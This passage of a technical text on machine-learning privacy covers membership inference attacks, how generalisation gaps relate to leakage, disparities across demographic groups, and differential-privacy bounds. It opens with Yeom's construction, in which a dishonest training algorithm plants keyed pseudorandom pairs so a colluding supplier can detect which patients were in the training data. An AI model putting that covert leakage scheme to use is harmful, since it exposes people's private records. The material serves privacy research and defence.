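Yeom and colleagues showed that a working network can leak a lot about membership even when its generalisation gap is small. They designed a training algorithm that colludes with the attacker. The algorithm and the attacker share a few secret keys and two pseudorandom functions, $F$ and $G$, whose outputs look random but are fixed by the key and input. $F$ maps a record's input to a scrambled input, and $G$ maps the same original input to a random-looking label.

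1. For every training record $(x,y)$ and every key $K$, the algorithm adds the artificial pair $(F_K(x),G_K(x))$ to the training data.
2. It trains a network on the enlarged data in the usual way.
3. To test a record, the attacker queries the network at $F_K(x)$ for each key.
4. The attacker answers "member" only if every label that comes back equals $G_K(x)$.

If $x$ is a photograph, $F_K(x)$ looks like random noise. A network that has never trained on the planted pairs can match their labels only by luck. With ten classes and three keys, it would match all three labels for about one record in a thousand if its predictions were unrelated to the planted labels.

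Ordinary records almost never coincide with a scrambled input, so the planted pairs need not affect predictions on real data. To prove this, Yeom and colleagues analysed a variant that stores the planted answers in a lookup table and otherwise leaves the original model alone. It requires that a record's input determine its correct answer. If the original algorithm's average gap is at most $\epsilon$, the variant's is at most

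$$\epsilon+knB\,2^{-d}+\mu,$$

where $k$ is the number of keys, $d$ is the number of bits in an input and $\mu$ is the chance that a fresh record duplicates a training record. With three keys, 10,000 patients, 100-bit inputs and $B=1$, the middle term is below $10^{-25}$. The attacker's advantage is $1-\mu-2^{-mk}$, where $m$ is the number of bits in a label, so each extra key brings it closer to the maximum.

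A real network has to learn the planted pairs instead of looking them up, and it might lack the capacity. Yeom and colleagues tested this with three keys on convolutional networks of different sizes. The attack worked poorly on the smallest networks, but above a certain size the advantage was at least 0.9 on all three image datasets. Test accuracy was lower than with honest training by 0.014 on MNIST, 0.047 on CIFAR-10 and 0.031 on CIFAR-100. The attack was almost as successful against the larger MNIST networks, which had an accuracy gap below 0.02, as against those trained on CIFAR-100, which had a gap of at least 0.8. The one-query loss attack had almost no advantage on honestly trained MNIST networks.

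A hospital could be exposed to this attack if it bought closed-source training software from a dishonest supplier. Comparing training and test accuracy on real records would not reveal the attack, because the supplier would query the model with scrambled ones.

### Does honest training hide leakage?

Honest developers do not plant keyed pairs, so the gap might still be a good guide to leakage in ordinary models, but the evidence is mixed. Kulynych and colleagues trained small neural networks and logistic regressions on census and Texas hospital records, then attacked them with a loss threshold. For a network with 32 hidden units, the accuracy gap was 0.013 on the census data and 0.069 on the hospital data, and the attack's advantage was 0.011 and 0.066 respectively. These figures describe one simple attack, and a better one might have found more leakage. Shokri's 100-class shopping model,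 also honestly trained, leaked far more than its gap would suggest.

Good performance on new patients does not rule out leakage either. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on a fixed radiology network's outputs for chest X-rays. They measured leakage by the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. For one classifier, this probability rose from 0.694 after 5 passes through the data to 0.907 after 30, while test performance stayed the same. The extra training probably improved performance on the training records, so this is not an example of leakage without a generalisation gap. But it does show that a developer who looks only at test results can miss a large increase in leakage.

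The objection is right that ordinary training has no known tendency to produce near-total leakage with almost no generalisation gap. But the models in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* left some patients highly exposed even though the researchers had taken explicit measures against overfitting.

### Differences between groups

Averages can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a model's accuracy gap is 0.1 for one half of the population and −0.1 for the other. The overall gap is zero, but an attacker who knows each person's group can use the gap attack on one half and reverse it on the other, for an advantage of 0.1. Kulynych and colleagues extended their theorem to show that the best advantage such an attacker can achieve within a group equals the total variation distance computed from that group's records alone.

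They measured the differences by training 200 networks on random halves of the census data. These are the averages for the network with 32 hidden units, using the census's own racial categories:

| Group | Records in dataset | Accuracy gap | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38,903 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Black | 4,228 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,303 | 0.069 | 0.058 |
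| American Indian or Eskimo | 435 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Other | 353 | 0.049 | 0.033 |

The overall advantage of 0.011 understates the risk to Asian and Pacific Islander people, which was about five times as high. Leakage was highest for the groups with the largest accuracy gaps. It was less consistently related to group size, since the American Indian group was small but had about as little leakage as the white majority.

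Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, offer an approximate argument for why small groups should leak more. When a developer adds record $i$ to the training data, the model's score on that record changes by roughly

$$|\Delta_i|\approx\frac1n\left|\nabla s(x_i)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i)\right|,$$

where $s$ is the score, $\ell$ is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the parameters, and $H$ is the average curvature of the loss over all $n$ records. Suppose the parameters that matter for one group hardly affect the others. Then only that group's $n_g$ records contribute to the relevant curvature, which shrinks by a factor of $n_g/n$. Inverting it multiplies the change by $n/n_g$, the $n$ cancels, and the change is proportional to $1/n_g$. A record in a group of 100 would then leave a trace 100 times as large as a similar record in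 a group of 10,000. The American Indian result suggests that groups in real data often share too much for this rule to hold.

In experiments on tabular datasets, Suleymanov and colleagues found that minority groups consistently leaked more. But two of their three attacks used whichever cut-off worked best on the records being tested. Kulynych and colleagues had checked this practice on a model that ignored its training data and so could leak nothing. For a group of 50 records, the practice still gave an apparent advantage of about 4%, because the best cut-off in a small sample fits chance differences. The third attack, a version of LiRA, is therefore better evidence.

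Large medical datasets show similar disparities. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* found that, in emergency-department records, patients with Medicaid insurance were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset, and Black patients were 31% more common. This may happen because the model encodes a patient's demographic group, making the patient easier to identify. Askari and Golnari tested a version of this idea on X-rays and found that how clearly the representation encoded a patient's sex, race or age barely predicted that patient's exposure. Removing most of the linearly readable demographic information did not reduce leakage. Unusual patients, such as those with many or rare findings, were more exposed, but most of the variation between patients remained unexplained.

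Making a model's predictions fairer does not reliably equalise the risk across groups. When Kulynych and colleagues required a logistic regression on the Texas data to give favourable predictions at equal rates across groups, the largest group became significantly more exposed than three of the others, a difference they had not detected without the constraint. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reduced the disparity directly in models trained with DP-SGD by adapting gradient clipping to each group.

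### When a smaller gap does mean less leakage

For a loss between 0 and $B$, the ordinary gap, the distance between the loss distributions and the best attacker's advantage always come in the same order:

$$\frac{|R_{\mathrm{gen}}|}{B}\;\le\;d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\text{loss})\;\le\;d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\text{everything the attacker sees}).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because Yeom's coin-toss attack, with its guesses reversed if necessary, is one of the attacks available to someone who sees the loss. The right-hand inequality holds because an attacker may see more than the loss. Reducing the last quantity lowers the upper bound on the other two, but a developer can reduce the ordinary generalisation gap to zero without changing the last quantity.

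The generalisation gap is a reliable guide to leakage when one number determines the whole distribution of what the attacker sees. This is the case when the attacker sees only whether each prediction is right or wrong, or sees only Gaussian errors centred on zero, which have the same distribution if their standard deviations are equal. In other cases, a smaller gap means less leakage if everything the attacker can observe, not only the average loss, becomes more alike on members and non-members. Kulynych and colleagues point out that this is much harder to achieve than good accuracy, because it has to hold for every output or internal quantity an attacker might use. Differential privacy can guarantee it for all of them at once by limiting the total variation distance between members and non-members for the trained model as a whole.

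## How differential privacy limits both the gap and the attacker

The generalisation gap and the attacker's advantage both compare a model that trained on a record with one that did not. Differential privacy limits how much those two models can differ, so it limits both quantities by the same argument, which Kulynych and colleagues give in *What You See is What You Get*. Differential privacy makes a training algorithm stable, so any bounded measurement of its models, such as the loss or the attacker's guess, has nearly the same average on training records as on new ones.

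### From privacy to stability

Call a training algorithm η-stable in total variation if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $S$ and $S'$ and every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\le\Pr[A(S')\in E]+\eta.$$

Replacing one patient's record then changes the probability of any outcome by at most η. This is differential privacy with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=\eta$.

To find η for a given ε and δ, imagine a test that examines a trained model and guesses whether the training data were $S$, which contains the patient's record, or $S'$, which contains someone else's instead. The test's false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it answers $S$ when the truth is $S'$. Its false negative rate (FNR) is the probability of the opposite mistake, which is one minus the true positive rate (TPR). Apply the definition of differential privacy to the set of models for which the test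 answers $S$, and then to the remaining models with $S$ and $S'$ swapped. The results are

$$\mathrm{FNR}+e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}\ge1-\delta,\qquad \mathrm{FPR}+e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR}\ge1-\delta.$$

As Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), an algorithm that satisfies both inequalities for every test and every pair of neighbours is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private, so the translation into error rates loses nothing. Adding the inequalities gives

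$$(e^{\varepsilon}+1)(\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR})\ge2(1-\delta).$$

The difference between the test's true and false positive rates is $1-\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FPR}$, so it can't exceed

$$\eta=1-\frac{2(1-\delta)}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

This holds for every test, so the algorithm is η-stable. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible δ, η is 0.46.

No smaller formula in ε and δ holds for every algorithm. Suppose the dataset is a single yes-or-no answer, and the algorithm outputs the true answer with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ and the opposite answer otherwise. At $\varepsilon=1$ these probabilities are 73% and 27%, and they differ by 0.46, the most the formula allows. Kulynych and colleagues extend this algorithm to show that the formula is also exact for positive δ.

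### From stability to both caps

It remains to connect neighbouring datasets with members and non-members. The proof relies on a swap.

1. Draw $n-1$ records from the population and call them $R$. Draw two more, $z$ and $z'$.
2. Train a model on $R$ and $z$. For this model, $z$ is a random member.
3. Train another model on $R$ and $z'$. For this model, $z$ is a fresh record.
4. Take any measurement $\varphi$ of a record and a model that always lies between 0 and 1, and apply it to $z$ with each model. The training sets differ in one record, so stability keeps the two expected values within η of each other.
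5. Average over all draws of $R$, $z$ and $z'$.

The result is

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{S,\;z\sim S}\,[\varphi(z,A_S)]-\mathbb{E}_{S,\;z\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\varphi(z,A_S)]\,\Big|\le\eta.$$

If the loss lies between 0 and $B$, setting $\varphi=\ell/B$ gives $|R_{\mathrm{gen}}|\le\eta B$. If $\varphi$ is instead the attacker's answer, with 1 for "member" and 0 for "not a member", the left-hand side is the membership advantage, up to sign. The advantage is therefore at most $\eta$, whatever the attacker computes from the model.

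A hospital that trains with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a negligible δ therefore knows, before running any tests or attacks, that its accuracy gap averages at most five percentage points and that no attacker has an advantage above 0.05. The same formula also gives a lower limit on ε from an observed gap. If an algorithm's accuracy gap averages 0.15, it can't satisfy differential privacy with ε below about 0.30.

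The cap on the attacker's advantage protects unusual patients as well as typical ones, because step 4 holds for every choice of $R$, $z$ and $z'$. Humphries and colleagues proved the same cap for the strongest attacker they considered, who knows every other training record. Kulynych and colleagues extended the argument to groups and showed that the cap does not loosen for smaller ones. In the earlier census experiment, training with $\varepsilon=0.1$ would have capped the advantage at 0.05 for every group, including the Asian and Pacific Islander people who were most exposed.

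The results above assume replace-one neighbours. A developer with an add-or-remove guarantee should double ε before using the formula. When the stated ε is 1, this raises the cap from 0.46 to 0.76.

The limit on the gap applies to the average over training runs, so individual models can have large gaps even when the average is small. Kulynych and colleagues describe an artificial algorithm whose classifiers are right on about half of new records. A coin toss decides whether each classifier is right on all of its training records or wrong on all of them. Every model therefore has a gap of about one half, positive or negative, but the average gap is about zero. Stability rules this out for large datasets. For a loss between 0 and 1, Kulynych and colleagues proved that with at least $2/\eta^2$ training records, the absolute size of the gap averages at most $4\eta$. At $\eta=0.05$, the limit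 is 0.2 for datasets of at least 800 records. Other theorems bound the gap of a single model with high probability.

### Three caps compared

Researchers reached this formula after two weaker ones. Yeom and colleagues proved that membership advantage is at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ when $\delta=0$. This follows almost directly from the definition of differential privacy, which lets a probability $p$ rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}p$, an increase of $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)p$. Membership advantage can never exceed 1, so the cap is uninformative when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.69.

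Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, improved the cap to $1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta)$. They used only the left-hand trade-off inequality, rearranged as $\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$. It sets a minimum false positive rate for each true positive rate, and the difference between the two is largest when the attacker finds every member. But such an attacker has no false negatives, so the right-hand inequality requires a false positive rate of at least $1-\delta$. The case that determines this cap therefore can't occur. Humphries and colleagues excluded this case by using both inequalities.

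With $\delta=0$, the three caps are:

| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ | $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$ | $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.72 (no limit) | 0.632 | 0.462 |
| 3 | 19.1 (no limit) | 0.950 | 0.905 |
| 8 | 2,980 (no limit) | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |

The newest cap is about half the older ones when $\varepsilon$ is small, but at $\varepsilon=8$ the improvement makes no practical difference. If a hospital trains a network at $\varepsilon=8$, the cap guarantees only that its accuracy gap averages at most 99.9 percentage points, which is true of any useful classifier. If the network has a small gap or resists attacks, this theorem does not explain why.

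Part of the weakness comes from describing a training procedure by a single pair of ε and δ. DP-SGD satisfies a different ε for every δ, and each pair gives its own two inequalities. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, combined these inequalities for the settings of a published image classifier. At a false positive rate of 10%, the combined inequalities limit the true positive rate to 61%, whereas the single pair at $\delta=10^{-5}$ allows 99.95%. They also found that the limits for this procedure almost match those for distinguishing two Gaussian distributions with equal variance and different means. If so, the 61% figure implies that no attacker's advantage can exceed about 0.56. This calculation uses a general rule from *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in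 Differential Privacy* (2025), which is that η equals the largest difference between the two rates anywhere on the combined curve.

For the same reason, two published values of ε are hard to compare if their δ differs. Gomez and colleagues give a case where a procedure with $\varepsilon=8$ at $\delta=10^{-9}$ is more private in every respect than one with $\varepsilon=6$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$.

### Confident accusations

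The inequality that Erlingsson and colleagues used is more informative about an attacker who rarely makes false accusations:

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta.$$

Suppose an insurer wrongly classifies one non-member in a thousand as a member. With a negligible δ, the insurer can correctly identify at most 0.27% of members at $\varepsilon=1$, 0.74% at $\varepsilon=2$ and 2.0% at $\varepsilon=3$. In a dataset of 10,000 patients, the insurer can identify at most 74 on average at $\varepsilon=2$. At $\varepsilon=8$ the right-hand side of the inequality is almost 3. A true positive rate cannot exceed 1, so the inequality limits the insurer only when the false positive rate is below about one in 3,000.

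At a false positive rate of zero, the attacker's true positive rate cannot exceed δ, whatever the value of ε. An attacker can therefore identify 15% of members without misclassifying any non-member only if δ is at least 0.15.

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* combines both trade-off inequalities into a cap on advantage at each false positive rate. Precision, which matters more to the insurer when members are rare, is also capped. When $\delta=0$, the true positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate, so seeing the model multiplies the odds of membership by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If 1% of the insurer's customers are in the hospital's data, precision can't exceed 7% at $\varepsilon=2$ but could reach 97% at $\varepsilon=8$.

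The hospital can also lower the insurer's starting odds that a patient is in the training set. Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) propose in *Bounding Membership Inference* that a developer with more data than it needs should train on a random subset. If the insurer knows that a patient gave data to the hospital, its precision at $\varepsilon=2$ is at most 88% when the hospital trains on half of its patients, and at most 45% when the hospital trains on a tenth. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, subsampling weakened the LiRA attack much more than lowering $\varepsilon$ did.

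### Related records

The swap in the proof requires $R$ to have the same distribution whether or not $z$ is a member, which independent draws ensure. If a training set instead comes from a single region, learning that one patient is a member makes it more likely that the other members live in that patient's region.

Humphries and colleagues tested how much this matters, using standard attacks not designed to exploit relations between records. On the census data they had split by clustering, the attacks came close to perfect inference at $\varepsilon\ge1$, although the cap at $\varepsilon=1$ is 0.46. In another experiment, the non-members were half men and half women. A network trained only on women with $\varepsilon=0.01$, where the cap is 0.005, leaked about as much as one trained without privacy on a balanced sample.

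Less artificial splits also increased leakage. When Humphries and colleagues trained on heart patients from one hospital and took non-members from three others, the attacker's advantage was clearly higher than when they shuffled the four datasets together. The increase was smaller with Texas hospital records from one health region. Even two extracts from the same US census, prepared by different researchers, differed enough to help the attacks, and DP-SGD did little to stop them. As a control, Humphries and colleagues mixed members and non-members and redrew both groups at random. The advantage then exceeded the cap only slightly, in the small heart datasets. They attribute that excess to sampling without replacement, which the theorem does not cover.

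In the most extreme case, all $n$ training records are identical, so learning that one of them is $z$ reveals the whole dataset. The proof then has to apply the definition of differential privacy $n$ times, which replaces $e^{\varepsilon}$ with $e^{n\varepsilon}$. With 10,000 records and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the exponent is 100, which is too large for the limit to be useful. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for attackers who want to learn a person's data. If records are independent, $\varepsilon$ limits what an attacker can infer about anyone, but if they are perfectly correlated, the limit can be $n$ times as large.

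A good objection to these experiments is that the attacks detect a difference between populations, not the effect of one record. If the hospital removed one local patient's record and retrained on the other 9,999, the attack would probably still classify that patient as a member. Erlingsson and colleagues give a contrived example in which every training image begins with a 0 pixel and every test image with a 1. An attacker can then separate them perfectly, however private the model is. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) reports a similar flaw in several current benchmarks, whose supposed members can be distinguished from the non-members even if the model never trained on those members.

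Differential privacy limits the effect of a submitted record on the published result, but it limits what an observer can infer about a person only under further assumptions, such as independent records. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) make this distinction precise in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, using the example of Ada and her son Byron, who consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. If someone changes only the answer that Ada submits, differential privacy limits the effect on the published result to ε, however the participants are related. Changing Ada's genes could also change Byron's genes and his answer, so the total effect could be twice as large.

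The reply correctly describes what differential privacy guarantees, but it is little comfort to a patient whom an insurer has correctly identified through the region. The limit on the generalisation gap also applies only to new records from the same population as the training data. A classifier may do far worse at a hospital in another country than on its training data, however small ε is.

A developer can restore the premise by picking the hospital's training set at random from a fixed pool of patients. An attacker who learns that one patient was included then learns almost nothing about who else was, even if the pool contains whole families, so the swap works within the pool. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) defines membership privacy this way and explicitly allows the pool to contain dependent records.

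### A tiny gap without differential privacy

A small generalisation gap and a weak attacker do not imply differential privacy. Suppose a hospital computes the average blood pressure of $n = 10{,}000$ patients and uses it as the prediction for everyone. With squared error, the generalisation gap averages $2/n$ times the variance of blood pressure, or 0.02% of it. If blood pressure follows a Gaussian distribution, even the best attacker in the membership game has an advantage of only about 0.003, because one patient changes the average by much less than its ordinary sampling variation.

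Yet this procedure is not differentially private for any finite ε with δ below 1. The same is true of every deterministic algorithm whose output ever changes. If two datasets produce different outputs, turn one into the other by replacing one record at a time. The output must change at some step, which gives neighbours $S$ and $S'$ with $A(S)\ne A(S')$. Let $E$ contain only the output $A(S)$. Its probability is 1 on $S$ and 0 on $S'$, so the definition requires

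$$1\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot0+\delta,$$

and δ must be 1. A network trained with a fixed random seed is in the same position, however well it generalises.

This reflects a real difference between attackers. Someone who knows the other 9,999 blood pressures can multiply the published average by 10,000, subtract the known values and recover the last patient's blood pressure exactly. Differential privacy protects against this attacker, whereas the membership game assumes an attacker who knows only the population.

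### Algorithms for which the gap equals the privacy loss

Privacy and generalisation do coincide for one class of algorithms, if privacy means an average instead of a worst case. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, started from the privacy loss, the log-ratio that the moments accountant tracks. Differential privacy with $\delta=0$ requires this to be at most ε for every model and every pair of neighbours. On-average KL-privacy requires only that its average be at most ε:

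$$\mathbb{E}_{S,\,z'}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim A(S)}\left[\log\frac{p_S(h)}{p_{S'}(h)}\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $p_S(h)$ is the probability density of model $h$ after training on $S$, and $S'$ is $S$ with its record $z_1$ replaced by a fresh record $z'$. The inner average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

The theorem covers algorithms that choose a model at random, with a preference for low training loss:

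$$p_S(h)=\frac{1}{K_S}\exp\Big(-\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h,z_i)\Big).$$

A larger γ makes the preference stronger, and $K_S$ scales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Among all algorithms with the same average training loss, this one has the most random output, hence the name "maximum entropy". Wang and colleagues note that the class includes Bayesian posterior sampling and several standard methods that add noise to achieve differential privacy.

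For such an algorithm, most of the terms in the privacy loss cancel, because $S$ and $S'$ share all but one record:

$$\log\frac{p_S(h)}{p_{S'}(h)}=\gamma\,[\ell(h,z')-\ell(h,z_1)]+\log K_{S'}-\log K_S.$$

$S$ and $S'$ are both random samples from the same population, so $\log K_S$ and $\log K_{S'}$ have the same average and cancel when we average the privacy loss. The model $h$ was trained on $z_1$ but not on $z'$, so the average difference between its losses on them is the generalisation gap $R_{\mathrm{gen}}$. The average privacy loss is therefore exactly $\gamma R_{\mathrm{gen}}$.

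For these algorithms, a small gap does limit membership inference. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. Combined with the swap argument, it gives

$$\mathrm{Adv}\le\sqrt{\gamma R_{\mathrm{gen}}/2}.$$

A gap of 0.02 limits every attacker's advantage to 0.1 when $\gamma=1$, but only to 0.71 when $\gamma=50$, so the same small gap guarantees much less protection when the algorithm fits its training data closely.

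The average can also be far below the worst case. In a simulated linear regression with losses of at most 16, Wang and colleagues found that the average privacy loss was orders of magnitude smaller than the algorithm's differential privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon=64\gamma$. That average describes a typical person in one particular population. If one patient in a thousand has an expected privacy loss of 20 and the others have none, the average is 0.02, although an attacker could identify that patient almost with certainty. The theorem also does not apply directly to most deep networks, because ordinary gradient descent and DP-SGD do not generally draw their models from a distribution of this form.

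## Generalisation guarantees for deep networks trained with differential privacy

A hospital usually publishes one network, and that network can have a large gap even when the bounds on the average gap are small. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, describe a procedure that nearly always returns a fixed model, which does not overfit, but occasionally returns one that overfits completely. If the procedure returns the overfitted model once in 100 runs, and that model has a gap of 0.5, the average gap is only 0.005, but one hospital in 100 publishes the overfitted model.

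Kulynych and colleagues use Markov's inequality to turn a bound on the average gap into a bound for a single network. Under this inequality, a positive quantity is at least $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and with enough data, the average size of the gap is at most 0.2, so the probability of a gap of 0.8 or more is at most 25%. For 95% confidence, the same argument gives a limit of 4, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. The hospital needs a high-probability bound, whose failure probability falls exponentially as the permitted gap grows, so that higher confidence requires only a slightly larger gap.

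### From adaptive data analysis to max-information

The first generalisation bounds based on differential privacy came from a problem in statistics. An analyst who notices a pattern in a dataset and then tests for it on the same data will confirm it too often, because the data suggested the question. Gradient descent reuses data in a similar way over thousands of steps, since each gradient depends on parameters already fitted to that data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that answers computed with differential privacy stay valid for the population even when each question depends on earlier answers. A later survey, *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), explains that differential privacy suits this problem because a sequence of private steps is itself private and later processing can't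 undo the guarantee.

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gave a simpler proof with the best possible dependence on the main quantities, and *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) refined the guarantees. The constants still matter a great deal when calculating a numerical bound. *Tighter Generalization Bounds for Iterative Differentially Private Learning Algorithms* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) lowered one high-probability bound on the gap from $13\varepsilon$ to $9\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the new bound is 0.9, and above about $\varepsilon=0.11$ it exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the gap.

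Much better numbers come from max-information, which Dwork's group introduced in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It compares two pairs: a trained model with its own training set $S$, and the same model with an unrelated dataset $\tilde S$ from the same population. For a small probability $\beta$, the approximate max-information is

$$\kappa=\ln\sup_{O}\frac{\Pr[(A(S),S)\in O]-\beta}{\Pr[(A(S),\tilde S)\in O]},$$

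where $O$ runs over all events whose probability for the real pair exceeds $\beta$. Anything that could happen to the real pair is therefore at most $e^{\kappa}$ times as likely as it would be for the unrelated pair, plus $\beta$.

Take the event that a model's average loss on a dataset is at least $t$ below its average loss in the population. If the dataset is unrelated to the model, its $n$ losses are independent draws, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a lucky sample to $e^{-2nt^2}$ for losses between 0 and 1. If the dataset is the model's own training set, the event is a generalisation gap of at least $t$, so

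$$\Pr[\mathrm{gap}\ge t]\le e^{\kappa-2nt^2}+\beta.$$

Setting the two terms equal gives a limit that holds with probability at least $1-2\beta$:

$$\mathrm{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

It remains to find $\kappa$. For differential privacy with $\delta=0$, the 2015 result was $\kappa\le\frac12n\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac2\beta}$. Lampert and colleagues cut the leading term to a quarter of that:

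$$\kappa\le\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{8}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac1\beta}.$$

They also keep an older limit of $n\varepsilon$, which takes over at about $\varepsilon=8$. With 60,000 records, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.025$, the two terms are 75 and 33. The gap is then at most $\sqrt{(108+3.7)/120{,}000}\approx0.031$ with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% raises this only to 0.033. Here are the limits at 95% for other budgets:

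| ε (with δ = 0) | 2015 bound, 60,000 records | Lampert and colleagues, 60,000 records | Lampert and colleagues, 60 million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.256 | 0.250 |
| 8 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At $\varepsilon=8$ the formula gives 2, and no gap can exceed 1.

The same calculation, with the attacker's answer in place of the loss, limits an attack's advantage against one particular network. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, an attack fixed before training has an advantage of at most 0.031 over the 60,000 members taken together, with 95% confidence. This is lower than the 0.05 cap on the average advantage because that cap must hold for datasets of every size, even a single record.

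### What δ does to the bound

DP-SGD needs a positive δ, which caused difficulties for years. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) extended the 2015 result to positive δ, but only for some combinations of ε, δ and β. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) used a version of the extended result for $\varepsilon\le1/2$ to derive a high-probability bound on the generalisation gap. The failure probability contains the term $c\,n\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}$, with an unspecified constant $c$. Even if $c$ were 1, keeping this term below 0.01 with 60,000 records and $\varepsilon=0.1$ would require δ below about $3\times10^{-15}$.

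Lampert and colleagues give explicit constants and prove that the bound can't hold if $\beta<n\delta$. Their counterexample is an algorithm that publishes one random training record with probability $n\delta$ and otherwise publishes nothing. Replacing a record affects the outcome with probability $\delta$, so the algorithm is differentially private with $\varepsilon=0$. But an unrelated dataset would almost never contain the published record, so the ratio in the definition of max-information can be arbitrarily large.

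This restriction matters at ordinary settings. With 60,000 records and the common choice $\delta=10^{-5}$, $n\delta$ is 0.6, so a guarantee at that $\delta$ does not imply any max-information bound that holds with 95% confidence. At $\delta=10^{-7}$, the limits in the table for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1$ hardly change.

The way round the restriction is Rényi differential privacy, which limits the quantity $\alpha(\lambda)$ that the moments accountant already tracks. For a chosen $\lambda$, let $\varepsilon_\lambda$ be a limit on $\alpha(\lambda)/\lambda$. Lampert and colleagues combine it with the chosen confidence into an effective privacy level, $\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\lambda+\ln(8/\beta)/\lambda$, and prove that

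$$\kappa\le v+2\sqrt{v\ln\frac2\beta}+\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{\lambda},\qquad v=\frac{n\tilde\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

The leading term has the same form as before. There is no minimum β, because a Rényi guarantee implies an ordinary guarantee for every δ. A developer can compute the bound for many values of λ and keep the lowest bound.

### Why more data alone does not help

As the training set size $n$ grows, these bounds approach $\varepsilon/4$, whereas most generalisation bounds shrink towards zero (see the last column of the table). A thousand times more data lowers the bound at $\varepsilon=1$ only from 0.256 to 0.250, because the leading term of $\kappa$ is proportional to $n$ and the formula divides it by $n$.

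The bound is nearly tight, because an artificial algorithm comes close to it. Suppose two diagnoses are equally common and nothing in a patient's record predicts which one is right. The algorithm publishes a prediction for every possible record. For a patient in the training data, it gives the correct diagnosis with probability 73%, and for everyone else it picks either diagnosis with equal probability. Swapping one patient for another changes the probability of any published list by a factor of at most $0.73/0.27\approx e$, so $\varepsilon=1$. The predictions are right about 73% of the time for training patients and 50% of the time for new ones. This gap of about 0.23 is the same with 60,000 patients as with 60 million, provided that possible records vastly outnumber patients.

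Simple data are an exception. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) derived bounds for discrete data that vanish as the number of records grows, with ε held constant. If a record consists of two yes-or-no test results, only four records are possible, and a large sample matches their true proportions so closely that little overfitting is possible. Photographs and full medical records have far too many possible values for this to help at realistic sample sizes.

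More data helps indirectly, because a developer with a larger training set can add more noise without losing accuracy, and so reach a smaller ε. Lampert and colleagues conclude that, at least by their analysis, stronger privacy, rather than simply more data, is the most promising way to guarantee generalisation.

### Which of two records was in the training data?

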